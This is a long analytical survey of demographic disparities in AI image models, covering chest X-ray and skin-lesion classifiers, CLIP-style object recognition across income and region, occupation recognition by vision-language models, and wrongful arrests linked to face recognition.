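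Predicting race from a model's features does not show that the model uses race in a diagnosis. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built disease classifiers from different layers of RAD-DINO. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late ones. Yet classifiers that used the early layers had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. The most elaborate classifier raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86 but did not consistently reduce disparities across the eight labels tested.

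Removing demographic information has shown more promise for age. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, mathematically erased sex, race and age from frozen features so that no linear classifier could recover them. Gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank. They used the test patients' data to work out what to erase, so the experiment is better evidence about causes than about whether the method is ready for hospitals.

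### Age gaps larger than those by race or sex

In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues tested three foundation models on 1.3 million chest X-rays. The largest disparities were between age groups, whose underdiagnosis rates differed by up to 28 percentage points. A stronger classifier raised the AUROC of RAD-DINO on frontal X-rays from 0.83 to 0.95, but disparities persisted in all three models. Lotfinia and colleagues also found significant age differences in AUROC within hospitals for 64 of their 117 classifiers. A new threshold is therefore unlikely to be enough to correct disparities by age, unlike those by race.

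Foundation models can miss more cases in young patients. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (2026) reports that on chest CT scans, classifiers built on three medical foundation models missed 63% to 80% of positive cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90. The study covered eight tasks, including diagnosing a blood clot in the lung and predicting later outcomes.

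One possible cause is that disease is rarer in the young. In the Spanish X-rays that Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues used, 6.2% of patients aged 60 or over had an enlarged heart, compared with 0.9% of younger patients. A model that can estimate age from an image may learn to lower its scores for young people, which improves its average accuracy but makes it miss more young patients who are ill. The reduction that Askari and Golnari achieved by erasing demographic information fits this explanation.

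In the CT benchmark, training that penalised one of the models, MedImageInsight, for revealing age cut its underdiagnosis gap from 33 to 7 percentage points and lowered its AUROC by only 0.011. The same training did not work reliably on BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text.

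## Skin images: skin tone and unfamiliar disease as causes of error

Both specialist skin classifiers and general models often do worse on darker skin, but skin tone is only one possible reason. Patients with darker skin may also have diseases that the developers left out of the training data. Foundation models perform better than a specialist cancer classifier on unfamiliar diseases, so switching to one could narrow some disparities. The available comparisons do not show that switching narrows the performance gap between light and dark skin for the same disease.

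Most of these studies group patients by type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (pale skin that burns easily) to VI (very dark skin that rarely burns). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough guide to skin colour.

### Three specialists on lighter and darker skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) tested three specialist models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*. Their test set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), consists of clinic photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied, so a laboratory had confirmed each diagnosis. For each lesion on darker skin (types V–VI), they looked for one with the same diagnosis on lighter skin (types I–II), in a patient of the same sex and similar age. If they found none, they accepted a similar diagnosis, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer.

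The table gives each specialist's AUROC. The last two columns leave out diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000.

| Specialist | Developers' own test | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI | Common diseases, I–II | Common diseases, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

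All three did much worse on DDI than in their original tests, partly because doctors mostly biopsy lesions that are hard to judge. All three also did worse on darker skin than on lighter skin. Leaving out uncommon diseases removed this gap for ModelDerm, whose training images came from Asian as well as white patients. Much of the gap remained for the other two, which were trained mostly on images of white patients. This suggests that both skin tone and unfamiliar disease caused errors, although most of the scores have margins of error of about 0.1.

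At the thresholds chosen on earlier data, the gap in cancer detection was larger. DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on lighter skin and 23% on darker skin, and ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%, respectively. HAM 10000 missed nearly all cancers regardless of skin tone.

The researchers later enlarged DDI to 656 images. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that fine-tuning on DDI closed the gap between light and dark skin. The earlier study had no training images with skin-tone labels, and training methods meant to protect groups on which a model does worse had not closed the gap. Dermatologists, who often supply the training labels for such systems, also did worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases.

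### A cancer specialist against three foundation models

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of unfamiliar disease. They compared four models:

- a specialist, which they tuned on about 35,000 images of skin cancers and other growths
- DermLIP and MONET, two domain foundation models for dermatology
- DINOv3, a generalist that learned from ordinary pictures

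They trained the same kind of simple classifier on each model's frozen features and tested it on new patients.

The first test used eight kinds of growth from the specialist system's training collections. The second used SCIN, a set of photographs that members of the American public took of their own skin. Most show rashes, infections and other conditions missing from cancer collections, and the researchers sorted the photographs into seven categories. The third used DDI, and the classifier only had to separate malignant from benign lesions.

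The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category so that common categories don't dominate. Guessing would score about 0.13 on the first test, 0.14 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst of three Fitzpatrick groups on DDI.

| Model | Familiar growths | Unfamiliar conditions | Unfamiliar, ten examples per category | Skin-tone gap (95% interval) |
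|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer specialist | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 (0.03–0.28) |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 (0.03–0.26) |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.10 (0.02–0.20) |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 (0.05–0.31) |

The specialist model was the best on familiar growths but the worst on unfamiliar conditions, where it did little better than chance. DINOv3, which had no training in dermatology, did better on those conditions. Kunwor and colleagues suggest that training the specialist to tell melanomas from moles made it discard the visual details that separate eczema from a fungal infection.

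They checked this without training a classifier. For each image, they found the ten images with the most similar embeddings and counted how many belonged to its category. On familiar growths, the specialist's share of matches was 42 percentage points above chance, the highest of any model. On SCIN it was only 6 points above chance, compared with 16 for DINOv3 and 23 for DermLIP. The specialist's embeddings of SCIN images therefore contained little that a new classifier could use.

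Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar disease matters more than skin tone. But their test of unfamiliar disease also changed the type of photograph. The specialist model was trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin, whereas SCIN consists of ordinary phone pictures. Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 may therefore come from the change of camera. The fall and the skin-tone gap also come from tasks with different numbers of categories, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

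The skin-tone results are even less conclusive. Each Fitzpatrick group had 55 to 77 test images, and only about a quarter of DDI's lesions are malignant. In a group of 55, one more missed cancer lowers balanced accuracy by nearly 0.04, so four more could account for the specialist's whole gap. The gap is the highest group score minus the lowest, which can never be negative, so the fact that the intervals exclude zero is weak evidence of a real difference. If a model detected half the cancers and correctly identified 70% of the benign lesions in every group, chance alone would still typically produce a gap of about 0.12.

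The specialist model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest, but random variation could also explain this. The figures of 0.14 and 0.18 are therefore no evidence that replacing the specialist model with DINOv3 would widen the gap. They also aren't evidence that skin tone hardly matters, because a real gap of 0.1 would fit the data just as well.

### How the mix of diseases creates a disparity

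A difference in disease mix can create a disparity on its own, as in the earlier example of early and advanced cases. The scores from Kunwor and colleagues give an idea of what a replacement might do. Suppose 80% of the patients in group A have familiar growths and 20% have unfamiliar conditions, while in group B the shares are 30% and 70%. If we treat the scores as shares of correct diagnoses, the results are:

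| Model | Group A correct | Group B correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer specialist | 54% | 33% | 20 points |
| DINOv3 | 44% | 36% | 8 points |
| DermLIP | 49% | 41% | 8 points |

Both replacements cut the gap by more than half, but DINOv3 does so mainly by making more errors in group A, while group B gains only about 2 points. With DermLIP, group B gains about 7 points and group A loses about 5. A clinic that sees many rashes and infections would have good reason to prefer DermLIP, but a skin cancer clinic would do better to keep its specialist model.

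Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on disease mix in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They tested a Google model that ranks 419 possible skin conditions from photographs and medical history. Its developers had tuned it on 41,290 cases, starting from an image encoder trained much like CLIP. On held-out cases from the same sources as its training cases, the correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions 83% of the time. On cases from Stanford, which had supplied no training cases, the figure was 74% for photographs taken by clinicians and 71% for those taken by patients.

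Infections were more common at Stanford than in the training data. When the researchers resampled the Stanford cases to match the training mix, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%. The model and the type of photograph stayed the same, so this rise is stronger evidence that the mix of diseases affects accuracy than the fall Kunwor and colleagues measured.

Rikhye and colleagues also found that the type of condition predicted the model's errors, while age, sex and skin type did not. The finding is weak for skin type because only 63 of the cases with a recorded type were V or VI. This gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a substantial disparity.

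The mix of diseases also complicates fairness tests on public collections. *MIFR* (2026) attributes a gap between skin tones on one outside test set partly to the set's mix of diagnoses. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, made up 74% of that set but 28% and 5% of the two training collections.

### What a clinic gains by adapting the model

In the test by Kunwor and colleagues, DermLIP scored 0.41 with ten labelled examples for each of seven categories, or 70 images, while the cancer specialist model scored 0.19 with the same examples. DermLIP scored lower with the full training set, at 0.36, which is odd because more examples usually help. The researchers did not tune the classifier for each model, so DermLIP's features could probably support a score above 0.36. They did not report these results by skin tone, and if a clinic's 70 images mostly show light skin, the classifier might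 not help its patients with darker skin.

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. When Rikhye and colleagues retrained their model on a random fifth of the Stanford cases, its accuracy on clinicians' photographs rose from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose to 84% when they instead used a fifth weighted towards conditions that were rare in the original training data. Retraining only the last layer worked just as well. The retraining brought the model closer to its original accuracy but did not change its performance across demographic groups.

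Evidence on adapting models for skin tone is mixed. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) studied SkinGPT-4, a vision-language model that its developers had tuned on more than 50,000 skin images. Dermatologists graded its answers on 300 SCIN cases. It scored 0.10 lower for diagnostic accuracy and 0.15 lower for usefulness to patients on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

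The researchers then froze SkinGPT-4's image encoder and trained a small classifier on SCIN cases balanced across the six skin types. They describe the result as fair, but their figures don't establish an improvement. They report an average "parity" of 0.75 in one place and 0.531 in another, and they define parity as a difference between groups but treat high values as good. The tasks also differ, because SkinGPT-4 wrote free-text diagnoses and the new classifier chose from a short list.

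Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, report a clearer gain. Their model adds small modules to a frozen vision-language model and chooses between them using an estimate of skin tone. The researchers trained the modules on about 335,000 images, including 8,220 from a collection of diseases on black skin. On 3,333 photographs of ten common conditions, the model was correct for 55% of patients in each of the two darkest skin groups, types V and VI. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial generalist, was correct for 31% of patients with type V skin and 26% with type VI.

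The adapted model did worst on the lightest skin, at 41%, so it reversed the disparity. On DDI, its accuracy for the worst-served group was only 7.1%, or about 15 correct diagnoses in 207 images. Another medical model scored 1.4%, or about 3 correct diagnoses, and Shen and colleagues call the difference a five-fold improvement.

### Commercial assistants on light and dark skin

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 78 SCIN cases. Gemini's first choice matched the consensus of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons, about as often as a third dermatologist's did (28.6%). On a looser measure, which counted a match if any suggestion agreed with any of the two dermatologists' suggestions, Gemini scored 68% and the third dermatologist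 74%.

Dolphin and Knowles reported no results by skin type and tested no specialist model. About 18 of the 78 cases came from people with type V or VI skin. With so few, the difference in agreement between these patients and the rest would have to be roughly 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

A larger test did find a gap. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) showed all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. An answer scored 3 if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing. The table gives average scores for the 171 malignant lesions.

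| Model | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT overall, but its advantage in identifying cancers disappeared on the darkest skin. Switching from ChatGPT to Gemini would therefore double the gap in cancer accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. On benign lesions, neither model did significantly worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Both models too often included a cancer among their suggestions for benign lesions, ChatGPT in 58% of cases and Gemini in 77%.

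The disparity on cancers may partly reflect which cancers each group had. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, found no images of basal cell carcinoma on type V–VI skin in DDI. A model that readily identifies this common cancer would therefore score higher on lighter skin even if skin tone had no effect on its accuracy. Bhagwat and colleagues did not report scores by both diagnosis and skin type, so the size of this effect is unknown. The difference in cancers between groups also weakens DDI as a test of skin tone with disease held constant, which is how Kunwor and colleagues used it.

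Comparing a single disease across skin tones avoids the problem but leaves very few images. Housley and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first choice was correct for 100% of melanomas on type I–II skin and 43% on type V–VI skin. The margins of error imply that there were five melanomas in the first group and seven in the second.

Shah and Agarwal (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of products in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*. They tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and three phone apps sold for skin diagnosis on the same 102 DDI images. ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 10 of 34 lesions on the lightest skin and 6 of 34 on the darkest. The apps scored 10 and 8, 9 and 6, and 5 and 5, respectively. ChatGPT had the largest gap, at four lesions, but one app had a gap of three, and ChatGPT detected 53% of cancers in both groups. Shah and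 Agarwal do not report which models the apps use, so some may also run on general models.

Telling a general model the patient's skin type does not seem to solve the problem. In the test by Bhagwat and colleagues, adding the correct type to the prompt did not significantly improve either model's accuracy. When the prompt gave a badly wrong type, such as V–VI for a patient with type I–II skin, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its suggestions in 10 of 97 cases and added it in 2.

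## Everyday objects and people in images: results by region, income and gender

Zero-shot models mostly still show the gap that conventional image classifiers have between rich and poor homes in error rates on household objects. In one large comparison, the gap between Europe and Africa was slightly wider with the best CLIP model than with older classifiers. The languages of the training captions mattered more than the amount of training data, and retraining one layer of a model on representative pictures narrowed the gap most. For pictures of people, the wording of a question can determine whether a general model makes more errors for men or for women.

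The conventional models in these tests label each picture from a fixed list of objects, usually the list from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. They are specialists only in a loose sense, because nobody tuned them for household goods.

### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP, as explained earlier, picks the label whose embedding is nearest to the photograph's. The user usually puts each candidate label into a sentence such as "a photo of a bed". CLIP then measures how closely the image's embedding x and each sentence's embedding t, both lists of numbers or vectors, point in the same direction:

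Similarity = (x · t) ÷ (|x| × |t|)

Suppose CLIP scores a photograph 0.27 for "rug", 0.24 for "bed" and 0.15 for "stove". It labels the photograph "rug", but would have labeled it "bed" if the user's list had not included "rug". The result therefore depends on the other labels on the list as well as on the picture.

An English label can fit homes in some parts of the world better than others. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sleeping, for which people may use a Western bed, a charpai (a woven cot) in Nepal or a straw mat in Malawi. In Dollar Street's household photographs, a straw mat can be labelled "bed". CLIP learned that word from web captions, where it probably refers to mattresses and frames far more often than mats, so it may well match the mat more closely to "rug". The test would then count an error for the Malawian home, although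 "rug" fairly describes the picture.

Such disagreements about names are common. Nwatu and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare Dollar Street's labels with the objects in the pictures and found a mismatch in 38% of images in the average category. This supports the earlier suspicion that labels cause part of the measured income gap, at least if mismatches are more frequent in poorer homes.

### A similar gap in older and newer models

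Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tested CLIP on about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among CLIP's top five. Accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower for low-income than for high-income homes, and it varied similarly between regions. Five other models had comparable gaps, even though they differed in architecture and training method and one was trained on a billion images.

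CLIP had an easier task in this comparison because it chose among Dollar Street's own labels. Most of the other models chose among thousands of ImageNet categories, which the researchers then matched to Dollar Street's. The results are therefore good evidence that CLIP did not remove the income gap, but they can't show whether it narrowed or widened the gap by a few points.

To find out why accuracy fell, annotators compared each photograph with three typical pictures of the same object and marked what was different. They marked texture as different in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were each more common in the low-income photographs that CLIP got wrong than in low-income photographs overall. Image resolution explained almost none of the errors. However, the "typical" pictures were mostly ones that a standard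 classifier had recognised with the most confidence, so the annotations partly measure how much a photograph differs from images that such models already recognise easily.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to rely less on texture. Its top-five accuracy on low-income photographs with unusual texture was 29.3%, compared with 25.2% for the standard version, but this does not show that the overall disparity shrank. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues separately tested the same remedy in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) and found that the gap between regions on Dollar Street grew from 15.2 to 16.2 points.

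Richards and colleagues compared 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a collection of about 62,000 photographs of everyday objects taken by people in six world regions. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.44 points on three harder variants of ImageNet, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street. Developers who followed the standard benchmarks would therefore have overestimated how much their models had improved in ordinary homes.

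Accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa. On Dollar Street, the gap between the two regions averaged 14.5 percentage points for ResNets, a family of conventional classifiers, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Replacing an average ResNet with that CLIP model would have widened the gap slightly on both image collections while improving accuracy in both regions.

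Richards and colleagues also report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled from the weakest to the best of the 98 models. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the weakest models' gaps are small partly because their accuracy is low in every region. Still, accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, so African households benefited less from the improvement in models.

Region and income are hard to separate in Dollar Street. In the photographs Gustafson and colleagues used, more than half of the African pictures came from low-income homes, but none of the European ones did. Much of the apparent regional gap may therefore be an income gap. GeoDE does not record income, and its smaller gaps may partly reflect easier objects and clearer labels.

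### Telling the model where the picture comes from

If CLIP associates the word "stove" too closely with Western stoves, a user could try describing how stoves look elsewhere. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues tested this on 23,114 Dollar Street photographs in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024). One method added the country to the prompt, as in "a photo of a stove in Burundi". Another asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, what the object usually looks like in that country. CLIP compared the photograph with each description and averaged the scores.

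The table shows accuracy in per cent for one version of CLIP, averaged over 95 kinds of object. The gap is in percentage points.

| Prompt | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe–Africa gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name only | 64.3 | 46.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 17.4 |
| General description | 64.2 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 15.4 |
| Country name | 63.9 | 49.6 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 14.3 |
| Description for the country | 65.2 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 15.6 |
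| Country name and description | 65.5 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 14.7 |

Adding only the country name narrowed the Europe–Africa gap by 3 to 4 points in all three versions of CLIP tested. In two of them, including this one, the gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell in Europe. Combining the country name with a description gave the best overall accuracy in every version, but in one it left the gap unchanged because accuracy rose as much in Europe as in Africa.

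The general descriptions, which had no country information, narrowed the gap in the table about as much as the country-specific ones, so some of the benefit probably comes from describing an object in more detail rather than from local knowledge. Adding a country also requires the user to know where the picture was taken, and it does not distinguish between rich and poor households in the same country.

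Nwatu and colleagues instead described what each object is for, replacing "bed" with an object that provides a place to sleep. They used CLIP to retrieve pictures for each category and measured recall, the share of the correct pictures it found. Compared with ordinary labels, the descriptions narrowed the recall gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type.

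The drawback was lower recall overall. For example, when the prompt described an object that cleans dishes and utensils, CLIP returned pictures of cooking utensils. A prompt that combined the object's name with its function worked better, raising recall substantially for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones. An organisation could try this without retraining the model, provided it checks recall for both groups.

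### Caption languages and the size of the training set

Developers often keep only images with English captions because this improves scores on standard benchmarks. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the downsides of this filter by training one set of SigLIP models on English captions alone and another on captions from all languages, translated into English. Both sets trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, so they differed in the mix of data, not the amount.

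| | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Gap between richest and poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

The English-only models recognised 62.4% of objects from homes with monthly incomes above $1,998, but 29.9% from homes below $200. Including the other languages reduced the gap by about 5 points. Accuracy rose in Africa and South America but fell in Europe and North America, so part of the reduction came from worse results in the better-served regions. The English-only models were more accurate on ImageNet, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked the models with the wider gap.

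The order of training can reduce the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on images from around the world. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the worldwide data first and then briefly on English captions. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and correctly named about 45.5% of landmarks around the world, compared with 44% for the English-only model. Training in the reverse order gave a worse compromise.

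More data of the same kind has done little to narrow the income gap. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs. They repeated the smaller collections so that every model received the same amount of training. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street.

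| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger collection reduces disparity, but it reduced the income disparity only for the small model. Averaged over the three model sizes, a hundred times as much data narrowed the income gap by about 1 point. With the most data, the large model recognised 34% of objects from the poorest homes and 66% from the richest.

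The gap between regions on GeoDE shrank from 3.6 to 2.7 points for the large model. Africa's error rate fell from 8.5% to 6.4% and Europe's from 4.8% to 3.7%, so Africa's rate remained about 1.7 times Europe's. Wang and colleagues also tried a common quality filter, which uses CLIP to discard pictures that match their captions poorly. The filter improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity, perhaps because CLIP gives low scores to the kinds of picture it handles worst.

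### Retraining one layer

The largest reduction in the regional gap came from an experiment that required much less computation. Richards and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street photographs. On other Dollar Street photographs, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points.

Some of the gain must come from learning Dollar Street's labelling conventions, for example that a straw mat can be a "bed". But the retrained model also improved on GeoDE, which it had not trained on. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The frozen layers therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise objects in African homes, but the original last layer did not use it well.

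On Dollar Street, the average error rate fell from 77% to 23%, and the gap between European and African error rates shrank by about the same proportion. The ratio between the two rates therefore probably changed little. The drop in errors matters more to a household than the ratio does, but it doesn't show developers that the remaining errors are spread evenly.

Buettner and colleagues tuned CLIP's prompts on 16 European photographs of each kind of object, leaving the model unchanged. With a standard tuning method, accuracy was 72.2% in Europe and 53.9% in Africa. Both figures were higher than without tuning, but the gap grew from 17.4 to 18.3 points. An organisation with labelled pictures only from its home market could therefore improve its product everywhere and still widen the gap. When the researchers also kept the tuned prompts close to descriptions of objects in other countries, accuracy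 rose to 73.6% in Europe and 57.2% in Africa, and the gap fell to 16.4 points.

Most of these models are several years old, and evidence on newer ones is limited. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score for predicting how well an image model will perform on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Models with better scores were more accurate at every income level, but the gain in percentage points was larger for richer homes. The photographs came from homes with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841, which excludes the poorest households, where earlier models did worst.

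None of these studies tests a conversational assistant on images of homes at different income levels. An assistant could use the rest of the room to work out that a mat serves as a bed, and say so. A test that accepts only one-word labels would miss much of that advantage.

### Recognising what people do

For pictures of people, the closest comparison is between general models of different generations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, asked nine conversational models to choose the occupation of the person in a photograph from a list of 52. They used 5,481 photographs from FACET, a benchmark in which annotators recorded each person's occupation and their apparent gender, age and skin tone. For comparison, they also ran CLIP and a conventional image classifier, ViT, neither of which specialised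 in recognising occupations.

The table shows recall, here the percentage of people whose occupation the model named correctly. The last column is the error rate for the darkest-skinned group divided by the rate for the lightest.

| Model | Men | Women | Lightest skin | Darkest skin | Skin-tone gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 49.6 | 51.6 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 9.1 points | 1.20 |
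| CLIP | 57.4 | 54.8 | 60.7 | 43.7 | 17.0 points | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 73.9 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 12.9 points | 1.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 11.5 points | 1.49 |

All the models did worse on people with the darkest skin. Replacing ViT with any of the other three would have widened the skin-tone gap, although GPT-4o and Gemini made far fewer errors in both groups. Replacing CLIP with GPT-4o or Gemini appears to narrow the gap, but the darkest group had only about 325 people, judging by the recall figures, so chance could explain that difference.

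The mix of jobs may also contribute. Wu and colleagues pooled results for 13 occupations, which they chose partly because earlier tests had found large gender differences in them. If people with darker skin more often had jobs that are hard to recognise from a picture, the pooled figures would show a gap even if skin tone had no effect.

The researchers then replaced the list with a question about whether the person had a particular occupation, which the models could answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Eight of the nine conversational models had higher recall for women with the list, but all nine had higher recall for men with the new question. GPT-4o's recall rose to 80.6% for men but fell to 69.7% for women, and its skin-tone gap shrank from 12.9 points to 1.1.

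The smaller skin-tone gap is not necessarily an improvement. Recall counts only cases in which the person has the occupation, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% for every group. Recall for LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, rose from about 50% to above 90%, which suggests that it often answered "yes" regardless of the picture. A fair comparison would also count how often each model answers "yes" for the wrong occupation. The reversal between men and women is harder to explain this way, because a general tendency to answer "yes" would raise recall for both. An organisation should therefore test the exact question wording it will use.

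These results can't replace a test of pedestrian detection. Every FACET photograph in the study contained one person, and the wording of the question implied that the person was there. A car's detection system has to find the person first, and its most serious error is to miss someone.

Larger training sets do not seem to weaken a model's gender associations. When Wang and colleagues used their models to match random ImageNet pictures to "male" or "female", the models matched about 85% of them to "male", even after training on 100 billion image-text pairs. Associations between gender and jobs such as nurse or doctor did not weaken either.

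Ali and colleagues had more success by altering CLIP's vectors after training. Their preferred method, fair PCA, compresses the vectors so that linear formulas can no longer predict a person's gender from them, while keeping as much other information as possible. On three tasks with celebrity photographs, it reduced the difference in recall between men and women with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the parts of the vectors that reveal most about gender also reduced the difference, but deleting too many made CLIP noticeably less accurate.

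## Documented harms in use

Tests measure how often a system makes errors for each group, while case reports start with a person affected by an error and record what police officers, shop staff or doctors did with the system's output. Most of the well-documented cases involve specialist systems, mainly face matchers. But police and retailers have used face matchers for much longer than general models, and an arrest leaves more records than a wrong answer in a chat. The number of cases therefore can't show which kind of system does more harm.

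### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine American wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), named 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested. The ACLU has represented several of them. All 14 arrests took place between 2019 and 2025, so the counts differ because their compilers knew of different cases or chose to include different ones.

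The total has since risen to at least 16. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put it at 15 and listed ten states whose police had made such arrests. Kentucky was not among them, but ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a case there. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not find him liable.

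*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), published in September, describes a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly linked to a crime. He is probably the North Carolina resident whose case the ACLU mentioned in June, so he does not add to the total. That man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

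The true number is almost certainly higher, because some defendants never learned that police had used face recognition, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, shows how the software's role can go unrecorded. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the match came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. He told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Officers arrested her in June 2021, and the ACLU made the case public almost five years later.

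In most of these cases, a person had a chance to catch the mistake. But a face search returns people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick one of them if shown that person in a photo lineup. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups tainted in this way. Robert Dillon was arrested in Florida after a sheriff's employee ran a face search with grainy surveillance pictures and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. His lawsuit alleges that police did not tell the court that another worker had called the suspect a regular customer, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

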